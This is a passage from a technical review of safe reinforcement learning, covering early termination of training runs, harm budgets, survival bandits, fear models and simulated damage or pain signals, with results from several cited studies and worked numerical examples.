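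The extra penalty counts harm against the agent a second time, because that harm already shortens its expected run. If the cost estimates are good, this double counting makes the agent more cautious than the supervisor requires. If they are too low, as is likely when an agent always uses the lowest of three estimates, the extra penalty may correct the error. The results don't show whether this explains the pattern, and the paper recommends that designers tune the penalties for each task.

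## Harm suffered while the agent is still learning

A finished policy can be safe even though training it caused a great deal of harm. Suppose a robot falls 3,000 times while learning, then once in every 1,000 runs with its finished policy. It would take three million runs for its falls in use to match its falls in training. In a simulator, those 3,000 falls use only computer time, but a real robot might break within the first ten.

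Some of this harm is unavoidable if nobody tells the agent what is dangerous. The two-place agent with a visible threshold of 5 ends up taking four units of harm per run, but it has to take the fifth unit at least once to discover that doing so ends the run. A designer can limit the harm the agent suffers in making such discoveries and try to make sure it doesn't have to repeat them.

### Ending training runs early

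One common method is to end a training run as soon as the agent breaks a safety limit and then start a new run. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in a deterministic environment with runs of fixed length, this method can lead to the best safe policy. Ending runs early doesn't change the reward of a policy that stays within the limit, but a policy that breaks the limit earns reward only until the violation and then receives a deactivation penalty. If the penalty is large enough, every unsafe policy scores below the best safe one.

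Early endings save time because the agent doesn't practise in states it should never enter. Sun and colleagues put a figure on the saving for forbidden states that the agent can't leave once it enters them. They compare the reward an agent loses while learning, in the worst case, with and without early endings. The ratio is at least

all states / (all states − forbidden states + 1).

The ratio is about 1.6 if 40 of 100 states are forbidden, and about 9 if 90 are. The proof takes its worst case without early endings from a task where every policy is allowed, so the ratio doesn't predict the saving on any particular task. The ratio also leaves out the saving from shorter runs.

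Ending a training run when the robot falls can have a large practical effect. Sun and colleagues trained three simulated walking robots with and without this rule. Both of their learning algorithms produced walking robots when falls ended the run, and neither did when the run continued. The usual bonus for staying alive can't explain the difference, because they removed it during training.

#### What the agent never sees

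The disadvantage is that the agent sees little of its environment beyond the places where it first makes mistakes. If an untrained agent has a 10% chance of ending its run at each step, it has a 12% chance of getting through 20 steps and a 0.5% chance of getting through 50. It therefore collects almost no experience of places 50 steps away, even if they are safe and hold most of the reward. Sun and colleagues call this limited state visitation. In their example, an agent moving at random stays near its starting point when touching lava ends the run, but wanders much farther when the run continues.

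Sun and colleagues address this by giving the agent a summary of its last few steps, produced by a recurrent neural network. Researchers had used such summaries to help agents transfer skills between tasks, and this method uses them to transfer skills between parts of one task. Sun and colleagues tested it in a maze where the agent started in the centre and had to reach the right-hand edge without touching lava.

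| Method | Successes in the easy maze | Successes in the hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, an ordinary learning algorithm | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| CPO | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| PPO with an adaptive multiplier | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| TD3 with early endings and the summary | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

In a separate test, the summary helped a lot when every run started in the same place. Starting runs in many places would also widen the agent's experience, but outside a simulator someone has to move the agent to each starting place.

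Sun and colleagues also tried ending runs early on tasks that allow some harm. In one task, a simulated car was allowed 50 units of harm per run, but they ended each training run at the first unit. This car took less harm and earned more reward than one that could see how much harm it was still allowed and how much time was left. Avoiding all harm may have been easier to learn than how to use an allowance.

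The stricter rule fails when the task requires some harm. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent inside a ring of lava whose budget allows one crossing. If training ends at the first contact with the lava, the agent never learns what to do outside the ring. In the two-place example, ending every run at the first unit of harm would keep the agent in the cool place, where its value is 10 instead of 16.88.

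### HASARD: limits with and without immediate termination

In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) compare gradual and immediate consequences in six tasks built on the video game Doom. The agent sees only the game's first-person view, and each task has three levels of difficulty. In the main experiments, the agent has a budget for average harm and can carry on after causing some. The six learning methods are:

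- PPO, which ignores harm
- PPOCost, which subtracts a fixed penalty for harm
- PPOLag, which adjusts the penalty with a multiplier
- PPOPID, which adjusts it with the PID controller described earlier
- PPOSauté, which adds the remaining budget to the state
- P3O, another penalty-based method

Each method was trained five times per task, for 500 million steps each time. PPOPID met the limits most reliably and often earned the most reward. At the easiest level of Precipice Plunge, where the agent has to climb down into a cave, PPOPID took 44 units of harm and PPO took 476, yet PPOPID earned 95% as much reward as PPO. PPOLag stayed close to the limits but often earned the least reward.

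The finished policies don't show how much harm occurred during learning. Tomilin and colleagues mapped where a PPOPID agent went while it learned Remedy Rush, a task that involves collecting health items and avoiding poison. The agent first wandered at random, then found a rewarding but harmful strategy, then became so cautious that it hardly moved, and only later learned to collect items safely.

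#### The hard rule

Tomilin and colleagues then made any violation either end the run or cause a severe setback in the game. They tested three of the methods at the easiest level. The table shows the results for PPOLag. The harm figures can't be compared between tasks, because each task measures harm differently.

| Task | What counts as harm | Reward with a budget | Reward under the hard rule | Harm under the hard rule |
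|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Carrying too much weight | 7.51 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Volcanic Venture | Touching lava | 42.40 | 1.15 | 12.49 |
| Remedy Rush | Picking up poison | 36.37 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Collateral Damage | Hitting neutral characters | 29.09 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Precipice Plunge | Damage from falls | 147.24 | 194.4 | 0.65 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | Injuries from explosions | 21.49 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

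In five of the six tasks, PPOLag avoided most harm by giving up nearly all its reward. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the harm incurred while exploring, which pushed the agent towards extreme caution. PPOCost had the same problem in most tasks, though it still earned a reward of 5.19 in Armament Burden.

PPOLag learned to act safely under the hard rule only in Precipice Plunge, where it even earned more reward than it had with a budget. Tomilin and colleagues say the agent reached the bottom without falling, but its average harm was 0.65. PPO and PPOCost, whose runs ended with an early fall, averaged exactly 10. If each fall counts as 10, PPOLag fell in about one run in 15.

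The layout of the cave probably helped. The agent earns reward for every bit of depth, so it can learn something useful without exploring far. Each step of the staircase is 24 units high and only falls of more than 96 units do damage, so the agent can misjudge a step without ending its run. By contrast, lava covers 60% of the floor in Volcanic Venture, and Remedy Rush starts with more harmful items than health vials.

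Armament Burden shows that an agent can learn from a setback without a penalty. Under the hard rule, an agent that picked up too much weight lost all its weapons. PPO received no signal about harm, but it learned to leave the heavier weapons behind because it never got a reward for them.

### Changing the harm budget during training

Tomilin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, starting with a generous budget and reducing it to zero as the agent improves. They did test raising the difficulty gradually. A PPOPID agent that spent 100 million steps on each level of Remedy Rush earned 18.82 at the hardest level, while one that spent all 300 million steps there earned 6.65. Both averaged less than 5 units of harm.

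*Enhancing Safe Exploration Using Safety State Augmentation* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) introduced Simmer as a follow-up to Sauté RL. As in Sauté RL, the agent sees its remaining budget, but the designer can start training with a small budget and raise it towards the final limit. The agent therefore has less room to cause harm while it is inexperienced.

The two-place example shows why the agent can build on what it learned with a smaller budget. With one unit left, it learns to stay cool. When the designer adds a second unit, the agent only has to learn that a hot step leads to a situation it has already learned to handle. Each further unit adds one new decision. An agent that starts with a threshold of 5 has to learn all these decisions at once, and it can take five units of harm per run while it learns.

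Sootla and colleagues tried two ways of setting the schedule. One uses a controller that responds to the gap between intended and actual harm, and the other learns when to raise or lower the budget. In their experiments, Simmer reduced safety violations during training, whether the limit applied to average harm or to every run. It also made training steadier and improved performance when the limit applied to the average.

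Starting with a low budget and raising it protects equipment during training, but it could produce the same paralysis as HASARD's hard rule if the agent can't earn any reward without some harm. Starting with a high budget and lowering it lets the agent find the reward first but causes more harm early on, so it suits a simulator better than a real machine.

### Survival bandits

An agent can't always restart after a failure. An investor who runs out of money can't make another investment, and an ethics committee may permanently stop a medical trial if patients do badly. *The Survival Bandit Problem*, by Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), studies agents that have only one run to learn from.

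A bandit problem is a series of choices among the same few options, each with unknown and random rewards. In the survival version, the agent starts with a budget B and adds each reward to it, including negative ones. Ruin is the first moment when

B + all rewards so far ≤ 0,

and the agent can make no more choices after that. Unlike a harm count, the budget can recover, because good results add to it.

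Suppose every result is −1, 0 or 1. An agent that keeps choosing one option forever faces ruin with probability

(chance of −1 / chance of 1)^B, or 1 if that is smaller.

Riou and colleagues tested three options with a budget of 9. The formula gives these risks:

| Option | Chance of −1 | Chance of 1 | Average reward | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 0.10 | 13% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
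| C | 60% | 40% | −0.20 | 100% |

Option A has the highest average reward, but option B is much safer. An agent that knew these figures would choose B until it had built up a comfortable budget and then switch to A.

An agent that doesn't know the figures has to try the options. Ordinary exploration fails here because a few bad early choices can end the run and lose all the reward the agent would have earned later. In an ordinary bandit problem, the same choices lose only a few units of reward, which matter less the longer the run lasts. For the same reason, no policy is best for every set of options. A policy that starts with the first option does well if that option is good, but if it is bad, another policy would do better by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the run.

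#### What a policy can guarantee

Riou and colleagues therefore look for a policy that no other policy can improve on in one situation without doing worse in another. To limit the risk of ruin, they divide the budget among the options, and the agent stops choosing an option once that option has lost its share. The agent is ruined only if every option uses up its share, so the chance of ruin is the product of each option's chance of doing so.

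With shares of 3, the chances are 0.8³ for A, 0.5³ for B and 1 for C, which multiply to a risk of 6.4%. An agent that knew B was safest would have a risk of only 0.2%. Riou and colleagues prove that no policy can have a lower risk than this rule for one set of options without having a higher risk for another.

Under this rule, if the agent keeps choosing A, there is a 51% chance that A eventually loses its share of 3 and the agent abandons the option with the highest average reward. The final method, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, gives the options new, larger shares once the total budget has grown enough. In this example, the first increase comes at a budget of 810, when each option gets a share of 270, which is too large for a short losing streak to use up.

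They prove that, for long runs, no other policy can earn more than this method on one set of options without earning less on another. The proof assumes that rewards are −1, 0 or 1 and that the agent knows how long the run will last. They conjecture that the same holds for other rewards between −1 and 1.

In 200 simulations of 20,000 steps, the new method ended in ruin 4.5% of the time. UCB, a standard method that favours options it has rarely tried, did so 10% of the time. A version of Thompson sampling, which chooses options according to how likely they are to be best, did so 30% of the time. Variants of the new method ranged from 4.5% to 8%, but 200 simulations are too few to distinguish them reliably.

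#### Adding a penalty for ruin

In *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, Veroutis and Godin (2024) give the agent an explicit penalty for ruin. Before each choice, the agent simulates 100 possible futures for each option by drawing at random from the rewards that option has already produced. It then compares the options by their average results, including the penalty, plus a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Their test had eight options, a starting budget of 0.5 and 500 steps.

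| Method | Share of runs that survived | Average final budget |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 19.5% | 0.81 |
| Simulated futures, no penalty | 34.6% | 1.49 |
| Penalty of 1 | 42.7% | 1.62 |
| Penalty of 10 | 69.7% | 1.72 |
| Penalty of 100 | 73.6% | 1.84 |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 74.6% | 1.74 |

Taking future losses into account improved survival even without a penalty. Penalties up to 100 raised both survival and the average budget, because an agent that survives can keep earning. A penalty of 1,000 added one percentage point to survival but lowered the average budget.

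The penalty also made agents more cautious in the last 50 steps. An approaching deadline usually weakens the threat of deactivation, but a fixed penalty for ruin becomes large compared with the reward that is left.

### Ruling out harmful actions with limited exposure

Stronger guarantees are possible when the agent can survive some damage. In Castellano and colleagues' work on machines with unknown chances of damage, described earlier, the agent permanently stops using a machine once it does damage. If three machines do damage 5%, 10% and 50% of the time, the agent uses them at most 20 + 10 + 2 = 32 times in total on average, however long it continues. It never drops a harmless machine, because a harmless machine never does damage.

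Finding every harmful machine takes longer, since the agent spends much of its time on harmless ones. Castellano and colleagues prove that the average number of uses is at most

[M + (K − M) × log(M + 1)] / (λ × μ),

where K is the number of machines, M is the number of harmful ones and μ is the lowest chance of damage among those. The number λ measures how evenly the agent tries the remaining machines, with 1 meaning that it picks among them uniformly. For ten machines, three of them harmful and none of those below 5%, the bound is about 254 uses. With 95% confidence, the agent finds all three within about 1,020.

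A designer who tolerates a small chance of damage can't use the one-strike rule, because every machine would eventually cause damage and be dropped. Castellano and colleagues instead have the agent keep a running score for each machine. Suppose machines with a 5% chance of damage are acceptable and those above 10% are not. Each damaging use adds log(0.10/0.05), or 0.69, to the score, and each harmless use subtracts 0.05. The agent drops the machine when the score passes a cut-off.

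With a cut-off of 3, which gives about a 5% chance of dropping an acceptable machine, the agent needs at least five damaging uses before it drops a machine. A machine that does damage 20% of the time would last roughly 35 uses, compared with 5 under the one-strike rule. Reducing the risk of dropping good machines therefore keeps bad ones in use for longer. The test gives no reliable answer for machines that do damage between 5% and 10% of the time.

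These guarantees assume that the agent gets a correct yes-or-no damage signal after each use, that the chances of damage don't change, and that the agent keeps trying every machine it hasn't ruled out. Castellano and colleagues extend the approach to agents that move between states, where damage can appear some time after the action that made it unavoidable. The agent still finds all unsafe actions in a finite number of steps on average, but a longer delay exposes it to more harm.

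### Forgetting a danger

Castellano and colleagues' agent keeps a list of the machines it has ruled out, so they stay ruled out. A neural network has no such list and uses the same parameters for all states, so later training on other states can change its estimate for a dangerous one.

As an agent learns to avoid failures, it becomes more likely to forget what causes them. Many algorithms learn from a store of recent steps and discard the oldest ones. Suppose the store holds a million steps and an untrained agent fails once every 1,000 steps. The store then contains about 1,000 failures, and a random batch of 32 steps includes one about 3% of the time. If the agent improves until it fails once every 200,000 steps, the store holds about five failures, and only about one batch in 6,250 includes any. The agent's estimate of the danger can then drift downwards until it tries the dangerous action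 again.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) reports that even in very simple tasks, agents periodically returned to disastrous states they had learned to avoid. A large penalty for each disaster doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can forget the penalty along with the disaster.

#### The danger classifier

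Their method trains a second neural network, the fear model, to estimate the probability that a state is close to a disaster. The designer sets a fear radius, which is the number of states before each disaster that count as dangerous. With a radius of 3, the last three states count as dangerous and states further away count as safe. The software stores the two kinds of example separately and trains the fear model on equal numbers of each, so dangerous examples remain half of the training data however much safe experience the agent collects.

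The agent then learns from the target

reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − λ × F(next state),

where F is the fear model's estimate, between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 0.5 and the fear model gives the next state an 80% chance of being dangerous, the target falls by 0.4. The designer can phase in λ during training, since an early fear model has seen few disasters and makes many mistakes.

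Choosing the radius means compromising between late warnings and false alarms. If a car needs ten steps to stop, a radius of 3 gives the warning only when the car is already in a doomed state. A radius of 50 would label many harmless stretches of road as dangerous and could keep the car away from them.

#### How much reward fear can cost

Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the reward an agent loses because of its fear. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy without fear spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, the best policy with fear earns at most λε less per step on average.

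The proof compares the policy that is best without the fear penalty to the one that is best with it. The penalty lowers the first policy's score by at most λε per step, where λ is the size of the penalty and ε is the share of time that policy spends in the danger zone. The second policy must score at least as well under the penalty, and its actual reward can't be lower than its penalized score, so it earns at most λε less per step than the first. With λ at 0.5 and 2% of the time in the danger zone, the loss is at most 0.01 per step. If the best route runs along the edge of a cliff and the agent spends half its time there, the loss could be as high as 0.25.

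This result concerns reward and doesn't guarantee that disasters stop. It also applies to the best policy under the penalty, which an agent in training may not find. Another result covers the fear model's errors.

#### Results in games

A fear model helped most clearly in Adventure Seeker, a small game in which the agent earns more reward the higher it climbs a hill but can fall off the far side. Agents with the fear model stopped falling within 14 runs, while agents without it kept falling.

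The results in three Atari games were more mixed. In Asteroids, the agent with a fear model did better than the ordinary one. In Seaquest, it earned considerably more reward but died about as often, so fewer deaths can't explain the gain. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary agent earned nothing in the time allowed, while the agent with a fear model learned to cross. Part of the benefit probably comes from faster learning, since the agent receives the fear penalty when it is in danger, before the disaster happens.

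### What later work changed

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used a similar classifier to block actions instead of penalising them. A person watched an agent play Atari games for about four hours and stopped it whenever it was about to do something disastrous. A classifier then learned to imitate the person and took over. When the disasters were simple to recognise, this prevented all of them, while an ordinary agent kept causing them because it forgot to avoid them. Blocking worked here because it doesn't depend on what the agent remembers. When the disasters were more complex, the classifier prevented only some of them, and the agent found situations that fooled it.

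Other researchers replaced the fixed fear radius with an estimate of the chance of failing at any point in the future. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) calls the network that makes this estimate a safety critic. Each state's estimate builds on the estimates for the states that follow, so the critic can identify risky states however many steps they are from a failure. The agent first trains the critic in a setting where failure matters less, then uses it to reject risky actions while learning a new task. Honari and colleagues' method, described earlier, also estimates the chance of future failure, but uses it to shrink rewards.

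Thomas and colleagues' agent uses a learned model to predict the next ten steps, so it can practise failures without causing them and relies less on stored examples of real disasters. But the model is itself a neural network, and it can become less accurate around dangers the agent has stopped visiting.

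## Damage signals the agent can sense and predict

The fear models and safety critics described above estimate danger from past failures. Many machines can also sense damage as it happens, for example from motor temperature, joint strain or contact force. A designer can turn these measurements into a negative reward, give them to the agent as an input, or both.

A negative reward is a single number that arrives after the action. It changes what the agent learns, but most agents don't receive their reward as an input, so further penalties have no effect once training ends. A damage input can show which part is overheating and by how much, and the agent can still respond to it after training. But the agent has a reason to avoid damage only if damage also affects its reward or survival.

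Suppose the two places in the running example look the same, and chance decides at the start of each run which one is hot. There is no deactivation threshold, and the harm charge is 2.5, so a hot step gives 0.5 and a cool step gives 1. An agent with no memory and no damage sensor receives 0.75 per step on average wherever it goes, for a total value of 7.5 at a discount factor of 0.9. The charge can't improve its choice, because the expected charge is the same in both places. An agent that senses whether its last step did harm can leave the hot place after one step, which raises its expected value to 0.75 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.75.

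### A robot arm with a damage input

*Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* (Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, 2017) compared the two uses of a damage signal on a simulated robot arm. The arm had a shoulder and an elbow and had to bring its hand within 10 mm of a target. Bending a joint close to its limit counted as potential damage. The signal began when a joint entered the outer 10% of its range at either end and was strongest at the limit.

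One group of agents received only a reward for reaching the target. The other three groups received that reward plus a punishment, a damage input, or both. The punishment combined the signals from both joints into one negative reward. The damage input had a separate value for each joint and a sign that showed which limit was close. The table compares these three groups with the reward-only group, and an asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

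| Added to the reward | Total error over training | Damage signal during training | Damage signal after training | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 44% higher | 50% higher | 23% higher* | 7% lower* |
| Damage input | 1% lower* | 3% lower* | 22% lower* | 31% lower* |
| Both | 19% higher | 27% higher | 18% higher* | 9% lower* |

Punishment slowed learning and increased the damage signal it was meant to reduce. After training, the signal was 36% lower in agents with the damage input than in punished agents, a statistically significant difference. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues also conclude that the input improved accuracy, but the evidence is weaker because the 31% improvement could be due to chance.

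They suspect that punishment did badly because the agent received it combined with reward in a single number. A reward of 100 with a punishment of 90 gives a total of 10, as does a reward of 10 with no punishment. This ambiguity can't have arisen in their own experiment, where the reward was either 0 or 10 and the punishment was at most 0.1 per step. Both amounts could always be worked out from the total, and the only information lost was which joint was at risk.

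The learning algorithm may be a better explanation. It moved the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected and ignored those that turned out worse, so a punishment could not push the policy directly away from a harmful action. A separate search also chose each group's learning settings by final accuracy, which could account for some of the difference in speed. In an earlier reaching study that Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues cite, punishing contact with the joint limits made learning faster. Their own result therefore applies to one combination of task and algorithm, and doesn't show that punishment generally impairs learning.

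The damage input contained no new information, because the agent already observed its joint angles. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues think the input helped by making similar positions easier to tell apart. A sensor that detected something otherwise hidden, such as a worn bearing, could be more useful.

### Separate values for reward and punishment

An agent can also learn from punishment without adding it to reward. In the two-place example with no threshold, staying in the hot place forever brings a discounted total of 30 in task reward and 10 units of harm, while staying in the cool place brings 10 and 0. If the penalty is 1.9 per unit of harm, an agent that learns only the combined value learns 11 for the hot place and 10 for the cool one. If the designer raises the penalty to 2.1, this agent has to learn the new values from experience. An agent that kept separate estimates of reward and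 harm can immediately calculate that staying in the hot place is now worth 30 − 21 = 9, and move to the cool one.

Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, had a different reason for keeping them apart. Ordinary value learning assumes that the agent will make the best choice at every later step, so the value of a path along a cliff doesn't reflect the drop beside it. Their algorithm, MaxPain, learns a second value that assumes the worst choices:

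reward value = positive reward now + γ × the highest reward value available next

pain value = negative reward now + γ × the lowest pain value available next.

If falling gives −10 and the discount factor is 0.9, stepping onto the path next to the cliff has a pain value of −9, even if the agent never falls. One step earlier, the pain value is −8.1. The agent weighs the two values against each other when it chooses an action, so it can prefer a slightly longer route that stays away from the edge.

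The worst case can be too pessimistic to be useful. In the two-place example, the worst future from either place is to end up in the hot place forever. With −1 for each unit of harm, the hot place has a pain value of −10 and the cool place −9, even though an agent that stays in the cool place takes no harm. In a world where every state could eventually lead to disaster, all the pain values would be bad and nearly the same.

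The designer also has to separate reward and punishment before adding them together. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) describes the usual method, which sends a single reward to the reward system if it is positive and to the punishment system if it is negative. If a hot step has a reward of 3 and a harm penalty of 2, the combined reward is 1, so the punishment system would receive 0 and have no record of the harm.

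#### Evidence for separate systems

Part of the case for separate reward and punishment systems comes from biology. In *Decision-making in brains and robots*, Lee and Seymour describe evidence that animals form habits through such systems, which track the best and worst outcomes. But Elfwing and Seymour acknowledge that brains may be built this way partly because negative quantities are hard to represent in biology. Computers represent them easily, so the case for using separate systems in robots needs evidence from robots.

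That evidence is mixed. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues describe an earlier maze-learning system with a module that learned only which actions led to punishment. The module reduced the number of steps needed to solve the maze. By contrast, *A Story of Two Streams* (2019) compared its own method with MaxPain and found that MaxPain did poorly at learning to play a game. The paper's method separates the two streams of value completely, while its version of MaxPain still used a shared value to pick the best and worst actions, so the result may depend on how a method separates the streams.

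Wang and Uchibe go the other way and connect the two systems more closely. In their method, the pain-avoiding policy provides the starting probabilities for the reward-seeking one:

probability of an action ∝ (its probability under the pain-avoiding policy) × exp(η × its reward value),

where η sets how strongly reward counts. Suppose there are two actions, η is 1 and the riskier action has a reward value 1 higher. An agent that ignored pain would choose it 73% of the time. If the pain-avoiding policy gives it only a 10% chance, the combined policy chooses it 23% of the time.

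Early in training, a few bad experiences could make the pain-avoiding policy reject a good action almost completely, and the agent would then learn little about it. Wang and Uchibe reduce this risk by mixing that policy with one that chooses every action with equal probability. In grid worlds and simulated robot navigation, they report that their agents learned more safely and steadily than agents using three comparison methods, with similar task performance. Their agents still learn from collisions, so the method doesn't prevent harm during training.

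### Evolved damage sensors in a simulated knee

Designers usually decide what a damage sensor should respond to. Maass, Janzen and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Afferent Architectures*, let an evolutionary algorithm decide instead. Their agent sets the work intensity of a simulated bricklayer, whose knee wears out over several decades. The agent can't see the accumulated damage directly. It has 64 sensors that respond to combinations of stress, strain and shear in the knee, each with a short memory:

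activation now = (1 − β) × previous activation + β × current response.

If β is 0.1 and a sensor starts at rest, one step at the maximum response of 1 raises its activation to 0.1, and ten consecutive steps raise it to 0.65. Ten steps with zero response then lower it to about 0.23. The sensor therefore reacts much more to sustained load than to a brief jolt. A weighted average of all 64 sensors gives one warning signal between 0 and 1.

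The evolutionary algorithm tries different sensor settings, trains an agent with each and keeps the settings whose agents perform well with little damage. In a test across simulated ages, the full system scored 0.166 on task performance, compared with 0.012 for hand-designed sensors and −0.024 for direct damage feedback without the warning signal. The warning signal was both an input to the agent and a penalty on its reward, so these results don't show which use helped.

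#### The predictive signal and the negative total

The system also includes a model of a healthy knee that predicts the next measurements. A large gap between the predicted and actual measurements raises the warning signal. The signal can therefore reveal abnormal behaviour before much damage builds up, although it doesn't forecast damage many steps ahead.

Maass, Janzen and colleagues tested the predictive signal by removing it and measuring cumulative damage at simulated ages of 60 and over, in ten runs of 1,000 steps. Damage was 4.01 without the signal and −0.045 with it. The paper defines damage as a quantity that can't be negative and doesn't explain the minus sign. The negative figure might be a change from an earlier level, with some healing, or a rescaled score. The paper reports a roughly ninetyfold difference by dividing 4.01 by 0.045 and ignoring the sign, so that ratio has no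 clear meaning. However, the gap between the two versions is large compared with the variation between runs, which supports the narrower conclusion that removing the signal increased measured damage.

After 50,000 training steps, the agents' average work intensity fell from 0.64 at age 20 to 0.53 at age 80, which the paper presents as learned caution. After 500,000 steps, the agents chose an action of about 0.99 at every age, while their warning signal rose from 0.13 at age 20 to 0.95 at age 80. The paper calls this protective behaviour, but if the action still means work intensity, longer training removed the caution.

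The system also stored past episodes of damage and warned the agent when a situation resembled one of them. Removing this memory did not lower task performance, which was 0.164 at age 20 and 0.488 at age 60. But without the memory, the warning signal was about three times as high and produced more false alarms. Maass and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of memory were mixed.

### Remembering which activity did the damage

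Memory matters more when the agent senses damage only while it is doing the harmful activity. Suppose the two-place agent avoids any place it remembers as harmful and assumes that other places are harmless. If it remembers only its last step, it goes to the hot place, leaves, and goes back once it no longer remembers the harm. With a threshold of 5, it is deactivated on the ninth step. If it remembers permanently, it takes one unit of harm and then stays in the cool place.

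Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, studies this problem in an agent that has only one body and doesn't know how fast that body wears out. The agent can't safely find out, because any test that would reveal the answer also wears the body. It can still notice which activities hurt. The felt signal for an activity is

load of the activity × condition of the tissue,

with the second factor rising as the tissue wears. The signal stops when the agent gives up the activity, and the same activity hurts more in a worn body.

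The agent records how much each activity produces and how much it hurts. It chooses the most productive mix of activities whose total recorded harm stays below a fixed limit. It updates an activity's numbers only by doing it, and the recorded harm for an untried activity starts at 0. When the limit forces the agent to cut back, it therefore switches to the most productive activity it hasn't tried, however harmful that activity actually is. If its memory lasts, it rules out the harmful activities one at a time until it reaches a less harmful one. If its memory is short, the recorded harm returns to 0 and the process repeats.

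Maass tested this on 2,000 simulated floor layers, whose knees wear out from kneeling at work. A career ends at 65, or earlier if the floor layer can no longer produce half the output of a healthy one.

| Agent | Average age at end of career | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Uses only the latest signal | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Remembers the signal for each activity | 59.6 | 36.1 |
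| Spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

The agent with the short memory returned to heavy work an average of 6.6 times per career, while the agent with a lasting memory never did. Remembering the signal lengthened 69% of careers and shortened none compared with ignoring it, although 23% of the floor layers produced less. The agent that spared the knee from the start had the longest careers, but it already knew which work was gentle.

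An agent trained on many different bodies can learn a good schedule without sensing damage. In the same world, one such agent worked until age 59.2. Adding the damage signal and memory extended its working life by only 0.65 years and slightly reduced its output. A damage sensor is therefore most useful when the designer can't collect experience from many similar machines beforehand.

#### Where sensing and memory help

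Maass ran the same comparison on three kinds of machine, and the results differed widely:

- A care robot that lifted patients worked for 323 months with the latest signal, compared with 51.5 without it. Adding a lasting memory shortened its service by 34 months. This robot could calculate the cost of every activity from its motor readings, so it didn't need to remember costs it had felt earlier.
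- A rover whose wear depended predictably on its load gained about 196 months from using the signal. Simple caution without a signal gave it 181 of those months.
- In a fleet where each machine had one kind of work it couldn't tolerate, the third incident destroyed the machine. Trained agents with the signal and memory lost 15% of their machines, compared with 55% without the signal and 53% without memory.

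Maass had predicted the fleet result before building that simulation. He expected damage signals to help when the danger differs unpredictably between individuals, is easy to avoid and does serious harm if ignored. However, he underestimated the loss rate. With the default amount of randomness in the agents' choices, the median was 38%, compared with his target of 15%.

The fleet experiment also separates the effect of the damage signal from that of the penalty better than the arm or knee experiments do. When Maass removed the penalty for sensed damage but kept the signal and memory, the agents lost 9% of their machines, which was not reliably different from 15%. A destroyed machine earned nothing more, so the agents already had a reason to protect it. They needed information about what was dangerous, and the extra penalty added little.

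All these bodies are simulated, and some details strongly affect the results. In the floor-laying model, for example, limiting the share of kneeling work turned the benefit of sensing into a disadvantage, so a simple rule about working conditions can make an elaborate damage sensor unnecessary.

### A pain signal that never switches off

In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) trained agents to find food in a seven-by-seven grid with no hazards, using a pain signal unrelated to physical damage. The agent scores its situation using the food reward and, in some versions, its expectations. A negative score counts as a sign of pain. From these signs, the agent estimates the probability that it is in a hidden "pain" state and subtracts a multiple of that probability from its reward.

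Petrowski and Gašić compare two models of pain. In the normal model, a bad sign is eight times as likely in the pain state as outside it. If the agent starts with a 22% estimate that it is in the pain state, one bad sign raises the estimate to about 70% and one good sign lowers it to about 6%. In the persistent model, which they call chronic pain, a bad sign has a 60% chance in both states, so the estimate stays at about 78% whichever sign the agent sees.

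The table shows how many of the 5,000 steps the best agents of each kind spent on the food when it moved every 1,250 steps.

| Score based on | No pain signal | Normal signal | Persistent signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Food and expectations | 2,371 | 3,814 | 4,215 |
| Food, expectations and a target level | 4,195 | 4,210 | 4,236 |

The persistent signal helped most in the first two versions, where agents found the food faster after it moved. But their running total of "well-being", the reward after subtracting the pain estimate, stayed negative. For the best food-only agent, for example, food was worth 0.7 and the constant deduction was 0.9 × 0.78, or about 0.7, so each step on the food gave a reward of about 0 and every other step gave about −0.7.

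Such an agent is in effect penalized for every step away from food. Learners commonly start by valuing every action at 0, so actions that have led to −0.7 soon look worse than untried ones, and the agent keeps exploring. The last row of the table supports this explanation, because the target level there already works as a fixed deduction and adding pain made almost no difference. When the food stayed in one place, the normal and persistent signals also performed about equally well.

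These agents can't end their runs early. In a task with deactivation, the same constant deduction could make ending the run attractive, as subtracting a constant did in the two-place example. The result also comes from the best of more than 300,000 reward settings per environment. Among agents that used food and expectations, the persistent signal produced the worst performers as well as the best.

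#### Function and feeling

Here, "pain" and "well-being" describe calculations. Petrowski and Gašić say their models don't represent clinical pain. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues use "nociception" (the detection of actual or possible damage) rather than "pain", because pain is by definition an experience. Maass says his agent implements nothing emotional. In *Pain*, Seymour describes pain's core function as directing behaviour away from harm, and a machine could do that whether or not it feels anything.

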